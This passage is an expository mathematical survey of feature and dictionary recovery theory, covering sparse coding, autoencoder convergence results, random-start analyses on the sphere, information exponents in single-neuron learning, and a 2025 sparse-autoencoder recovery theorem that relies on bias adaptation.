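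The algorithm uses the singular values of M to identify pairs that share exactly one feature. None of these values is large if the pair shares no feature, and at least two are large if it shares two or more. The algorithm therefore keeps a pair only if the first singular value is large and the second is small. It also discards any direction it has already found. With 384 features and three active at random in each point, about 2.3% of pairs share exactly one.

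A pair shares a particular feature and no other with probability of order s²/n². About (n/s)² pairs, times logarithmic factors, are therefore enough to find every feature, or roughly 16,000 pairs in this example before the logarithmic factors. Estimating M takes about ns data points, and all pairs can reuse the same ones. The method needs a somewhat stricter incoherence condition, with μ at most of order 1/(s log³ d), but it doesn't require n as an input.

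Together, the spectral start and the update loop provably recover the full dictionary from unlabelled data in polynomial time, with n > d, but most of the search happens before the gradient-like updates begin. In practice, people start from random vectors or data points. Arora and colleagues list whether random starts succeed as an open question, and theorems about random starting points on the sphere address it for single directions.

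### A local learning rule

Part of the interest in this loop comes from neuroscience. Arora and colleagues sketch a network with three layers: one holds the input x, one computes the reconstruction error, and one holds the activations z. The connection between error unit k and output neuron i stores entry k of w_i. It changes in proportion to the product of the two units' activities, which is a form of Hebbian learning. Each connection can update without information from elsewhere in the network, which backpropagation through many layers would require.

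However, a plain product of activities gives Olshausen and Field's update. For the sign rule of the main theorem, the connection would have to use only the sign of the output neuron's activity. The output neurons must also compute z before the middle layer computes the error. Arora and colleagues describe how neurons could carry out each operation in the initialisation, including finding the top singular vector, but they don't know of a two-layer network that does all of it.

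### From the loop to autoencoders

The update loop is close to an autoencoder with tied weights, where the threshold step is the encoder and the sum Σ z_j w_j is the decoder. In a ReLU autoencoder of the kind used on language models, however, the coefficients are nonnegative, so interference no longer cancels on average, and the weights follow the gradient of the full reconstruction error, which passes through both the encoder and the decoder.

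In *Sparse coding and autoencoders* (2017), Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues study such a network near the true dictionary, with the bias set in advance instead of trained. If every w_i is within δ of v_i, and the coefficients average m₁ when nonzero, the interference at a neuron averages at most m₁s(δ + μ). Subtracting twice this bound before the ReLU keeps neurons off when their features are absent. If δ and μ are small enough and the coefficients don't vary too much in size, each neuron is active exactly when its feature is present, with high probability.

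They then prove that the expected gradient is close to zero throughout this neighbourhood. A neuron is active on only about s/n of the data, which alone makes its gradient small, but the proven bound is of smaller order than s/n. Their simulations are mainly evidence that rare activation makes the gradient small. In the sparsest setting, raising n from 256 to 4,096 lowered the gradient from 0.0137 to 0.0006, while s/n fell from 0.0041 to 0.0003. In the densest setting of that test, the ratio of the gradient to s/n rose from 1.4 to 4.3. The formula for s also never gave more than 2.3 active features per data point.

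A small gradient is a much weaker condition than the correlation condition, because it doesn't show that the updates point towards the feature. It can occur at a minimum, at a saddle or in a flat region. Rangamani and colleagues plot the loss along a random direction through the true dictionary. The loss falls towards the dictionary, which suggests a local minimum but leaves most directions untested. The loss appears flat near the dictionary when there are 256 features and about five are active per point, a setting outside the range of their support theorem. They suspect that the bias has turned off every neuron there, which would also make the gradient zero.

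Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) show in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* that gradient descent on the reconstruction error, with each weight vector rescaled to length one, converges geometrically to a small neighbourhood of the true dictionary. The starting weights must again be within order 1/log d of the true features, and the theorem assumes asymptotically many samples. The proof covers full-batch gradient descent but not the stochastic version that people use in practice.

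Their conditions for nonnegative coefficients require a bias between −(1 − δ)a₁ + a₂δ√s and −a₂δ√s, where the nonzero coefficients lie between a₁ and a₂ and the weights are within δ of the features. If the bias is too close to zero, interference activates the wrong neurons, and if it is too negative, weak features go undetected. With a₁ = a₂ = 1, δ = 0.1 and s = 4, any bias from −0.7 to −0.2 works. At s = 16 the range narrows to between −0.5 and −0.4, and above s = 20 no bias works. If the largest coefficient is twice the smallest, the limit drops to s = 5.

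The same theorem requires μ to be at most δ/s. In the case with s = 4, this limit is 0.025, well below the Welch bound for 384 features in 100 dimensions. The corresponding result for mean-zero coefficients and a hard threshold instead of a ReLU allows s up to order d/log d. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their sparsity limit is restrictive in the nonnegative case, which most resembles a modern sparse autoencoder, and that the limit may come from their analysis.

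### Refining the coefficients

All of these methods estimate the coefficients in a single pass, which leaves errors even with a perfect dictionary. Suppose the features v₁ and v₂ have a cosine of 0.2, and x = v₁ + v₂. The dot product of x with each feature is 1.2, although the true coefficients are 1, so the reconstruction is 20% too long. One can correct this by computing the reconstruction error, x − 1.2v₁ − 1.2v₂, and adding its dot product with each feature to that feature's estimate, which gives 0.96. Repeating this step with the new estimates gives 1.008 and then 0.998.

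*NOODL* (2019), an online method that learns the dictionary and the coefficients together, builds this kind of repeated refinement into the algorithm. Its analysis tracks the coefficient error over R rounds. With a coefficient step size η_x, the contribution from round r is multiplied by (1 − η_x)^(R−r), so early errors shrink geometrically. Other features interfere in proportion to their overlap.

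*Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning* (2021) turns the rounds into layers of a neural network, an approach known as unrolling. Each layer does one round of refinement with the same dictionary, and backpropagation through the layers gives the dictionary's gradient. A tied sparse autoencoder has only the first of these layers, so overlap between active features distorts its activations even when every neuron points exactly along its feature.

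## Random starting points on the sphere, 2015 to 2025

The update loop of Arora and colleagues needs starting weights that are already close to the features. Other theorems allow random starting weights but have a weaker goal, which is for updates without labels to take a single weight vector w to any one of the features. This vector has length one, so it is a point on a sphere, and it keeps that length after every update. The objective favours directions in which w·x is usually near zero and occasionally large, instead of measuring reconstruction error.

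### Cubing the alignments

Suppose there are d orthogonal features in d dimensions, and their coefficients h_i are independent, symmetric around zero and have variance one. Write c_i = w·v_i for the alignment with feature i. Because the features are orthogonal, the squared alignments add up to 1, and w·x is the sum of the c_i h_i. Averaging its fourth power over the data gives

E(w·x)⁴ = 3 + κ Σ c_i⁴, with κ = E h⁴ − 3.

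The number κ is zero for a Gaussian coefficient and positive for a heavy-tailed one. Sparse coefficients can have very heavy tails. If a coefficient is nonzero in 3% of the data points and Gaussian there, κ is 97.

Only the sum of fourth powers depends on w. It equals 1 when w points along a feature and 1/d when w is an equal blend of all d features, so maximising it leads to a feature.

The gradient is proportional to the average of (w·x)³x, whose component along v_i is κc_i³ + 3c_i. Subtracting 3w leaves a vector with components κc_i³. The fixed-point update replaces w with this vector and rescales it to length one, which cubes every alignment c_i up to a common factor. If w's alignment with one feature is 1.2 times its alignment with another, the ratio becomes 1.7 after one update, 5.2 after two and 137 after three.

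Suppose there are 100 dimensions and one feature leads the other 99, which are all tied, by 1.2 to 1. The neuron's alignment with that feature starts at 0.12, barely above its alignment with the others, and rises to 0.17, 0.46 and 0.997 over three updates. A lead of 1.1 to 1 takes about one more update, since the ratio is 13 after three updates and over 2,000 after four. An exact tie never breaks, but a random start produces one with probability zero.

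If the coefficients have different tails, the neuron learns the feature with the largest √κ_i |c_i|. At equal variance, a Gaussian coefficient that is present in 1% of the points has a κ of 297, compared with 27 for one present in 10%. The neuron can therefore learn the rarer feature even if its initial alignment with that feature is about 3.3 times smaller than with the more common one, at least with unlimited data.

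The calculation requires the coefficients to have mean zero, but they need not be symmetric. It therefore also applies to nonnegative coefficients once the mean of the data is subtracted, provided κ is still positive.

Ordinary gradient ascent also favors the leader but is slower. With learning rate η, each step increases c_i by a relative amount of order ηκc_i², which is only about ηκ/d at a random start. The lead therefore needs on the order of d/(ηκ) steps to grow substantially.

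### A loss with no bad minima

The fourth moment is only one possible objective. Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I*, minimise a smooth version of the average absolute value:

f(w) = average of λ log cosh(w·x/λ), subject to ‖w‖ = 1.

For small λ, this is close to the average of |w·x|, which is smaller for a feature than for a blend. Suppose each coefficient is 1 or −1 in 1% of the points and zero otherwise. The average of |w·x| is then 0.010 if w is a feature and about 0.014 if w is halfway between two features.

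An experiment on photographs motivated the analysis. Sun and colleagues cut each image into 4,096 patches of 8 by 8 pixels and used an alternating method to learn an orthogonal dictionary from 100 random starts per image. The final values of the objective differed by less than 0.1%, which suggests that the method wasn't getting stuck in poor local minima, although the dictionaries themselves may have differed.

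*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere II* (2015) assumes that each coefficient is nonzero independently with probability q and Gaussian when nonzero. For orthogonal features, its theorem mainly requires q < 1/2, λ of order d^(−5/4) or less, and enough data. Under these conditions, the sphere can be covered by 2d overlapping sections, one around each feature and one around its negative, and each section contains exactly one local minimum, very close to its centre.

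Around that minimum, the loss is bowl-shaped. Slightly further out, it slopes down towards the feature. Beyond about 1.3 degrees, it curves downward along the line through the feature in the flat coordinates that the proof uses. This outer region covers nearly the whole sphere and can contain saddles, where the gradient is zero, but no minima.

Sun and colleagues use a trust-region method to escape from saddles. At each step, the method fits a quadratic approximation to the loss, including its curvature, and minimises that approximation within a small radius. It reaches a feature from any starting point.

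The bounds are polynomial but very large. The theorem for orthogonal features requires about d³/(λ²q²) data points, up to logarithmic factors. For fixed q, this is of order d^5.5, or 100 billion points in 100 dimensions before constants. With the largest permitted step size, the bound on iterations is of order d^13, or 10^26 in 100 dimensions. Sun and colleagues call their estimate of the number of steps pessimistic and say their aim was to prove that polynomial time is enough.

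More usefully, the full method recovers the whole dictionary for any q below 1/3. It adds a step that turns each approximate answer into an exact one, and a procedure that removes features already found. With 384 features, the bound on q allows almost 128 active ones per point. The linear programs of Spielman and colleagues stop working when the number of active features per point is slightly above order √n, and √384 is about 20.

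If there are still exactly d features but they aren't orthogonal, whitening makes them nearly orthogonal by multiplying each data point by the inverse square root of the data's covariance matrix. The bound on the amount of data needed then grows as the eighth power of the dictionary's condition number, which measures how unevenly the dictionary stretches space. A condition number of 2 multiplies the bound by 256.

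### Sparsity or independence

The same model appears in independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding directions along which the data are statistically independent. The theorem assumes both sparsity and independence, so Sun and colleagues tested which one matters. They plotted the loss for coefficients that were sparse but dependent, and the features were still the minima. With independent coefficients drawn from a uniform distribution, the features changed from minima to maxima as the coefficients became less sparse. They conclude that sparsity makes their algorithm work.

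The fourth moment shows why such a reversal can happen. If a coefficient is nonzero with probability q and its nonzero values are uniform around zero, scaling it to variance one gives κ = 1.8/q − 3. This is negative when q is above 0.6, so a feature then minimises the fourth moment instead of maximising it. For Gaussian values, κ is 3/q − 3, which stays positive until q = 1. This matches Sun and colleagues' suspicion that the Gaussian case reverses only at 1, although the exact crossing point may differ for their loss.

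### Plain gradient descent

Gradient descent can slow down near saddles even when there are no bad minima. For some functions, it takes exponentially long to get past the saddles, even from a random start. Gilboa, Buchanan and Wright (2018), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent*, show that this doesn't happen for orthogonal features.

They begin with a simplified loss that corresponds to one active feature per data point. Its stationary points are all the nonzero vectors whose alignments with the features are each −1, 0 or 1, scaled to length one. In three dimensions it has 26: 6 minima at the features and their negatives, 8 maxima, and 12 saddles halfway between two neighbouring minima. In 100 dimensions it has about 5 × 10^47, of which 200 are minima.

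The saddles still do little harm. With very small gradient steps, w moves to the feature with the largest absolute alignment, as in the cubing argument. It ends at a saddle or a maximum only if two or more features tie for the largest. Near a tie, the gradient separating the largest alignments is small, but it still widens the gap. If ζ is the relative gap between the top two, a ratio of 1.2 to 1 gives ζ = 0.2. Each step multiplies ζ by at least a constant slightly above 1.

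In d dimensions, a random start has a lead of at least ζ₀ with probability at least 1 − 2 ln(d) ζ₀. For d = 100, this bound is 91% for a lead of 0.01 and 99% for a lead of 0.001.

For the full loss with q < 1/2, gradient descent comes within a distance of order s of a feature after at most order

(1/(ηq)) (1/s + d ln(1/ζ₀))

steps, with a learning rate η of order qs/d up to logarithms. For a fixed accuracy s, this grows like d²/q², again up to logarithms, which is far better than d^13. Both bounds are upper limits, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient descent is faster in practice. It does show that recovery doesn't require computing curvature.

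Gilboa and colleagues emphasise that a higher success probability requires few extra iterations. Lowering ζ₀ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises ln(1/ζ₀) only from 4.6 to 6.9. But the number of data points their proof requires grows like d⁴/(q²ζ₀²), up to logarithms, so the same change multiplies it by 100. This growth may be an artefact of the proof, which controls the random error in the gradient over the whole region at once.

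*Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries* (Bai, Jiang and Sun, 2018) removes the smoothing and minimises the average of |w·x| itself. This function has a kink wherever w·x = 0 for some data point, so the method uses subgradients. At a kink, a subgradient can take any value between the slopes on the two sides. The paper proves recovery from random starts, again for orthogonal features and under mild statistical assumptions. This brings the theory a little closer to neural networks, since the ReLU also has a kink.

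### Finding the remaining features

A single run finds one feature, and independent runs often find the same one again.

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, avoid these duplicates by learning all d vectors together and keeping them orthogonal. They maximise the sum of (w_j·x)⁴ over all the vectors and data points. In the simple model above, the average over the data is 3d + κ Σ (w_j·v_i)⁴, which is largest when each w_j matches a different feature. A natural update cubes every vector's alignments, then replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix, using one singular value decomposition.

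Zhai and colleagues prove that with nearly the minimum amount of data, the global optima are very close to the true features, up to order and sign. They prove only local convergence, so they don't show that a random start reaches one of these optima.

### More features than dimensions

Orthogonality is essential to the cubing argument. When n exceeds d, whitening can't make the features orthogonal, and each one contributes to the others' alignments. After removing the part of the fourth moment that the covariance determines, the update for features with equal κ is

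u = Σ c_i³ v_i,

followed by rescaling. This is tensor power iteration, named after the fourth-order array of numbers (a tensor) that one can build from the features. The alignment of u with v₁ is

c₁³ + Σ_{j≠1} c_j³ (v_j·v₁).

The second term is zero for orthogonal features, but for random features much of it is a multiple of w. Each v_j has a component c_j w along w, so u contains (Σ c_j⁴) w, which is about (3n/d²) w. This multiple of w preserves the current alignments instead of cubing them, and it grows with the number of features n.

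For 384 features in 100 dimensions, 3n/d² is about 0.11. Suppose the leading feature has an alignment of 0.3 and a typical one has 0.1. Cubing alone would raise the ratio from 3 to 27. With the 3n/d² term added, the new alignments are proportional to 0.3 × (0.09 + 0.11) = 0.060 and 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.11) = 0.012, a ratio of only 5. Random interference is about 0.008, which is small compared with the leading feature's 0.060 but not with a typical feature's 0.012.

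With 65,536 features in 1,000 dimensions, the leader starts at about 0.14 and 3n/d² is about 0.2. The first update then increases the leader's advantage over a typical feature by only about 10%, whereas cubing alone would multiply it by about 20.

*Lower Bounds for the Convergence of Tensor Power Iteration* (2022) proves limits on how quickly this iteration can converge when the features are random and outnumber the dimensions. The proof tracks how much of the vector still lies along its random start. The leading term for that part is a factor of 3n/d in the paper's scaling, which corresponds to the 3n/d² above. The iteration therefore doesn't converge as quickly in superposition as it does when the features are orthogonal.

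The updates can still settle close to a true feature even when they take a long time to get there. If w equals v₁ in the example with 384 features, the interference is small, and the next update has a cosine of about 0.998 with v₁. Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning*, prove a more general result for the fourth-power objective on the sphere. Every local minimum of their loss is close to a true feature, and every saddle has a direction of downward curvature, either over the entire sphere or within a sufficiently large region. If the result holds only within that region, a theorem about random starts would also have to show that w starts in the region or enters it.

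### The cost of a weak first signal

The cubing argument uses exact averages. Averaging over N data points instead adds a random error vector of length about √(d/N) to the update. At a random start, c is about 1/√d, so the useful signal c³ is only about d^(−3/2).

Suppose just one direction is non-Gaussian and all the others are Gaussian noise, a hard case for ICA. Ignoring constants, the alignment after one fixed-point update is about

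d^(−3/2) / √(d/N) = √N / d²,

as long as this is below 1. In 100 dimensions, a million data points give an alignment of 0.1, no better than the random start. Reaching an alignment of order one takes about d⁴ points, or 100 million. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) analyses this first step for FastICA, a widely used fixed-point algorithm, and proves that with too few data points, the alignment goes to zero as the dimension grows.

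Taking many small steps, each on a fresh data point, should require fewer points. Each step adds about ηc³ to the alignment c, plus a random change of about η. The alignment therefore takes about d/η steps to grow from 1/√d, and over those steps the random changes add up to about √(ηd). This sum has to stay below 1/√d, so η can be at most about 1/d², and the total is about d³ points. This is a rough estimate, not a theorem, but in 100 dimensions it would reduce the requirement from 100 million points to a million.

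When the data consist entirely of sparse features, learning is also easier than with one non-Gaussian direction. All d features contribute to the signal, so its total length is of order 1/d instead of d^(−3/2), and even the fixed-point update needs only about d³ points. The power of d depends on the first moment that distinguishes a feature from Gaussian noise. Here that is the fourth moment, which makes the initial signal c³. In the theory of neurons trained with labels, the information exponent measures the same kind of delay.

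## Single neurons trained with labels or paired views, 2020 to 2026

A neuron trained without labels can settle on any feature, whereas labels usually make only one answer correct. In a single-index model, each input x has a label y that depends on x only through v·x, its component along a hidden direction v, and the neuron has to learn v. Because there is only one direction to track, we can calculate how long training takes to reach v from a random start, and when it never does.

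### When one neuron can learn another

Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, take the label to be the output of a target neuron, y = σ(v·x), where σ is its activation function. A second neuron with the same σ minimises

F(w) = ½ E(σ(w·x) − σ(v·x))².

The gradient is the average of (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) σ′(w·x) x. Gradient descent reaches v from any start if the inputs vary in every direction and the slope σ′ stays between two positive constants. The ReLU has zero slope for negative values, so inputs where the neuron is inactive contribute nothing to its gradient.

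Sparse data can keep a neuron from learning its target. Suppose each input is one of the d coordinate axes, so exactly one feature is active, and every weight of the target v is 1/√d. A random start makes about half of the neuron's weights negative. Weight i matters only for the input on axis i. If that weight is negative, the neuron is inactive on that input, so the weight never changes. The positive weights converge to 1/√d. If all the weights start near zero, the neuron ends with a cosine of about 0.71 with v. Yehudai and Shamir prove that in a similar construction, the loss almost always stays at least a quarter of the way from its minimum to its value at w = 0.

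They also argue that periodic activations probably fail, even on Gaussian inputs, because the gradient barely depends on v. As stated, this is too broad, because the pull towards v becomes negligible only when the function oscillates quickly. For σ(z) = sin(ωz), the pull at a random start is about ω²e^(−ω²), which is about 0.37 for ω = 1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴² for ω = 10.

Their positive result covers nondecreasing activations, including the ReLU, and requires the density of the inputs in the plane through w and v to be at least β everywhere within a distance α of the origin. Then, unless w is too long or points almost exactly away from v, ∇F(w)·(w − v) is at least a constant times ‖w − v‖². This is the correlation condition that Arora and colleagues used for dictionary learning. The proof requires w to start within a distance of 1 from v. A very small random vector does so about half the time,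 so success is guaranteed only with that probability. With the ReLU and an input distribution that is the same in every direction, the angle between w and v never increases, and success is almost certain.

Sparse data aren't spread out in this sense, because in the plane of two orthogonal features, most points lie exactly at the origin and most of the rest lie on the two axes. The data do satisfy the condition if a little Gaussian noise is added, but the guaranteed rate shrinks with the square of the noise level.

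### What a bias changes

The neurons in a sparse autoencoder have biases. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that a bias makes even a single neuron harder to learn. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the inputs do not vary in that direction.

If the bias starts at a random value between −1 and 1 and the inputs are short, the neuron is inactive on every input almost half the time. Training then never changes it. Software libraries often start the bias at zero, which prevents this, but training can still fail. Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions and the target has a bias of −0.99995, so it is active only on inputs within about 0.6 degrees of v. In nearly half of all random starts, the neuron being trained is inactive on all of those inputs. Its gradient then contains no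 information about v, and training ends at a point no better than w = 0.

For inputs in a ball, Vardi and colleagues show that every stationary point other than w = 0 is either the target or a point where the neuron is inactive on every input. The inactive points form a flat region with the same loss as w = 0. Gradient descent therefore converges to the target from any starting point with a lower loss, given a small enough step size and mild conditions on the inputs. A small random w with zero bias nearly always has a low enough loss, provided the target's bias isn't too negative. The same argument raises the success probability in the 2020 result from about one half to nearly 1.

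Because of its limit on the target's bias, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a neuron that is rarely active. For a target with weights of length one, the bias can't be below about −0.1α. A neuron that is active on 1% of standard Gaussian inputs has a bias of −2.33, which requires α to be about 24. The density that far out is about 10⁻¹²⁹, and the guaranteed convergence rate scales with the sixth power of that density. Vardi and colleagues point out that on Gaussian inputs, failing to learn such a target causes little error because its output is nearly always zero, but small error isn't enough if the goal is to find the feature.

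### The information exponent

A neuron that eventually finds v may take a very long time to start moving towards it. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) show in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that one number largely determines this delay. They use spherical gradient descent, which rescales w to length one after each step, with each data point used only once.

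Let x be standard Gaussian and write the activation as a sum of Hermite polynomials, σ(z) = Σ a_j h_j(z). These polynomials have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard Gaussian. The first is z, and the next two are multiples of z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If c = w·v is the alignment, the average of h_j(w·x) h_j(v·x) is c^j, and products of different polynomials average to zero. The expected squared error is therefore

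2 Σ a_j² (1 − c^j),

plus a constant for any noise in the labels.

A random start has an alignment c of about 1/√d, so the lowest power of c dominates. The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which a_j isn't zero. It is 1 for the ReLU, z and z³, 2 for z², and 3 for z³ − 3z. Small changes to the function can have a large effect, since subtracting 3z from z³ raises the exponent from 1 to 3.

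Differentiating the term with c^k gives the growth law. With learning rate η, each step changes the alignment by approximately

c⁺ = c + ηC c^(k−1), where C = 2k a_k².

If τ is the number of steps times ηC, this is close to the differential equation dc/dτ = c^(k−1). The alignment grows from c₀ to order one in a time of about ln(1/c₀) for k = 2 and (c₀^(2−k) − 1)/(k − 2) for k ≥ 3. In 10,000 dimensions, c₀ is about 0.01, and the time is about 5 for k = 2, 100 for k = 3 and 5,000 for k = 4.

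The number of data points grows faster than these times because a higher k also requires smaller steps. The gradient from one data point has a length of about √d, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to v. After the step, rescaling w to length one reduces the alignment by about η²dc/2. For the signal ηc^(k−1) to be larger than this, η must be at most about c^(k−2)/d, which is d^(−k/2) at the start. For k ≥ 3, the rescaled time is about d^((k−2)/2), so the number of steps is about

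d^((k−2)/2) / d^(−k/2) = d^(k−1).

The same reasoning gives about d log d points for k = 2 and d for k = 1. The fourth-moment objective for unlabelled data has a signal of c³, which corresponds to k = 4, and its rough estimate was also d³. Ben Arous and colleagues prove these counts up to logarithmic factors when the starting alignment is positive. They also prove that with far fewer points, this method's alignment stays near zero.

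Once the alignment reaches a fixed positive value, about d more points bring it close to 1, whatever k is. In 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues used 300,000 points to learn z² from a random start and 90 million to learn z³ − 3z. Starting from an alignment of 0.5, the neuron learned either function with 1.5 million points or fewer. A good starting point, like the one Arora and colleagues construct from pairs of data points, therefore removes the need for most of the data when k is 3 or more.

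A neuron that leaves its random start may still not align fully with v. If its activation differs from the function that produced the labels, each coefficient a_j² becomes a product of two different coefficients, and that product can be negative. In one of Ben Arous and colleagues' examples, the loss is c⁴ − c² plus a constant. This loss has its minimum at c = 0.71, so the neuron quickly moves to about 45 degrees from v and stays there.

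### Finding the direction with less data

The count d^(k−1) applies to one particular method. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, reduce it to d^(k/2) for k ≥ 3 by averaging the loss over many directions around w. For k = 3, the smoothed loss replaces c³ with the average of (c + λu)³, apart from a common scale factor, where λ sets the amount of smoothing and u is the alignment between v and a random direction perpendicular to w. Since u averages to zero and u² averages to about 1/d, the result is c³ + 3cλ²/d. Its slope is 3c² + 3λ²/d, and the second term doesn't vanish when c is small.

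In 10,000 dimensions with λ = d^(1/4) = 10, at the start the first term is 0.0003 and the second is 0.03. Smoothing therefore strengthens the signal about a hundredfold relative to the noise. The benefit disappears once the alignment reaches about 0.1, but by then the slowest part is over. In experiments with k = 3, 4 and 5 and up to 8,192 dimensions, the number of data points grew roughly as d^(k/2).

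For 10,000 dimensions, leaving out constants and, for k ≥ 3, logarithms, the counts are:

| Information exponent k | Rescaled escape time | Data points, ordinary loss | Data points, smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10⁵ | no smoothing needed |
| 3 | 100 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 5,000 | 10¹² | 10⁸ |

With squared error and fresh data, the gradient depends on the labels only through averages of y times some function of x. Damian and colleagues give a lower bound for methods that use only noisy versions of such averages, and it corresponds to about d^(k/2) data points.

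Using the same data twice gets around this restriction. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) take two gradient steps on one batch of order d points. The first step adds a multiple of yx to the weights. When the second step uses the same x, w·x already contains a multiple of y, so the second gradient depends on y nonlinearly. This is equivalent to transforming the labels, which can lower the information exponent. For example, y = z³ − 3z has exponent 3, but cubing the label lowers the exponent to 1, because the average of y³z is 324 rather than 0.

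In simulations with 5,000 dimensions and 15,000 points, two steps on the same batch produced a clearly positive alignment for this function, while steps on fresh batches produced none. But if the labels are an even function of v·x, every transformation of them is also even, so the exponent can't fall below 2. Dandi and colleagues prove that in that case no fixed number of steps on a batch of order d produces an alignment that persists in high dimensions.

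Allowing more steps also solves the problem for even polynomials. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, draw a new batch after every two steps and need only about d points, up to logarithmic factors, for any polynomial of fixed degree. The number of points their method needs depends on the generative exponent g, the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the labels. It is at most 2 for polynomials. For g ≥ 3, the method needs about d^(g−1) points. The guarantee covers only neurons whose randomly chosen activations have suitable coefficients. A small output scale lets each neuron evolve almost independently.

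*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lowers this to d^(g/2) points, or d if that is larger. Up to logarithmic factors, this matches the known lower bound for a broad class of algorithms that learn from noisy averages over the data. The function z²e^(−z²) has g = 4, so in 10,000 dimensions the requirement falls from 10¹² points to 10⁸. If only r coordinates of v are nonzero, with r well below √d, about r^g points are enough, which is 160,000 for r = 20 and g = 4.

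### Labels and pairs on mixtures of features

In single-index models, the inputs are Gaussian and have no features of their own. When the inputs are mixtures of patterns, training with labels can also make a neuron ignore some of them. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, study inputs that mix background patterns with ones that determine the class. They prove that gradient descent exploits the structure of the inputs to find effective features among exponentially many candidates. Linear models on a polynomial number of features chosen independently of the data can't reach as low an error.

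Labels can help a neuron learn a rare pattern that distinguishes the classes over a more common one that doesn't. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 equally often, a background pattern appears in 10% of the inputs in each class, and a class pattern appears in 2% of the inputs with y = 1 and none of the others. In the average of yx, the background pattern cancels between the two classes, while the class pattern remains with a weight of 0.01. Training on reconstruction error instead favors the background pattern, which is ten times as common overall.

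But a label that depends on many features can also mix them together. The average of yx then contains a little of each feature, and every neuron that follows this gradient picks up some of the mixture. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) find a related problem. Ordinary training on clean data leaves small, dense mixtures in the hidden weights, which make the network vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, small changes to the input chosen to cause errors. They prove that ordinary training can leave a ReLU network vulnerable to perturbations of a certain size, while adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs, makes it robust to all perturbations of that size. They attribute the improvement largely to removing these mixtures.

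A neuron can have a high cosine with a feature and still contain such a mixture. Suppose the features are the axes of a 10,000-dimensional space and a neuron has a weight of 1 on one feature and 0.002 on each of the others. Its cosine with the main feature is 0.98, which passes every recovery threshold mentioned so far. On a point with three active features, the mixture changes the neuron's response by less than 0.01. But adding 0.05 to every coordinate changes the response by 1.05, about as much as adding the whole feature. Without the mixture, the response would change by 0.05.

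Contrastive learning trains a network without labels, teaching it to give similar outputs for two views of the same input, such as two crops of a photograph, and different outputs for unrelated inputs. *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) is about how features develop under this kind of training.

Paired views can remove noise that reconstruction would preserve. Suppose a feature with weight 1 appears in 3% of the inputs and is shared by both views, while each view has independent noise with mean zero and variance 0.1 along another direction. Training a neuron to reconstruct a single view favors the noise direction, because the feature's variance is only about 0.03. In the average of x x′ᵀ over pairs of views x and x′, the noise disappears and the feature remains. This works only if the noise differs between the views. Even then,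 the average can't separate several orthogonal features that have the same frequency and strength, because it is the same in every direction of the space they span. Separating them still requires a nonlinear objective that exploits sparsity.

### Many features competing for one neuron

Without labels, every feature pulls on the neuron at once. If the features are orthogonal and the objective treats them separately, the growth law applies to each one:

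dc_i/dτ = C_i c_i^(k−1).

Rescaling w doesn't change the ratios between the alignments. For k ≥ 3, the feature with the largest C_i c_i^(k−2) at the start wins. When k = 4, this is the same rule as for the fourth-moment objective, where the feature with the largest √κ_i |c_i| wins.

A high exponent k slows down learning from labels, but here it also makes a neuron favor one feature over a blend. Suppose two equally strong features start with alignments of 0.03 and 0.02. For k = 1, both alignments grow by the same amount and the neuron approaches an equal blend. For k = 2, the ratio between the alignments stays at 1.5. By the time the leading alignment reaches 1, the ratio has grown to about 18 for k = 3 and about 37 for k = 4. A strong low-order term in the objective can therefore speed up learning but lead the neuron to the wrong direction. Data with nonnegative coefficients produce such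 a term because their mean is a blend of all the features.

Competition also shortens the search. In 10,000 dimensions, a neuron trained with labels has to learn one particular direction, and its initial alignment with that direction is about 0.01. If it can learn any of 10,000 features, its largest initial alignment is about 0.04, which for k = 4 reduces the rescaled escape time from 5,000 to about 310.

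Reusing data to transform labels doesn't directly apply to a neuron trained without labels. The results on biases are more relevant. With a negative bias, a neuron updates only on points where w·x is large, and these are more likely to contain its leading feature. This can increase a small initial lead, as long as the bias isn't so negative that the neuron is never active.

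## The 2025 recovery theorem for sparse autoencoder neurons

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen and colleagues present a training method for sparse autoencoders that relies on the selective effect of a negative bias. They prove that a simplified version recovers every feature from random starting weights, even when there are more features than dimensions and the coefficients are nonnegative. The simplified version needs only a few iterations but an enormous number of neurons.

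### Holding the activation frequency

L1 penalties and TopK rules control how often a neuron is active only indirectly. Bias adaptation controls it directly. The gradient trains the weights but not the biases. About every 50 gradient steps, the algorithm computes the share of recent data points on which each neuron was active and compares it with a target frequency p:

- If the share is above p, the bias goes down by 1% of the neuron's largest recent value of w·x + b.
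- If the share is below one in a million, the bias goes up by 1% of the average of these largest values in the neuron's group.

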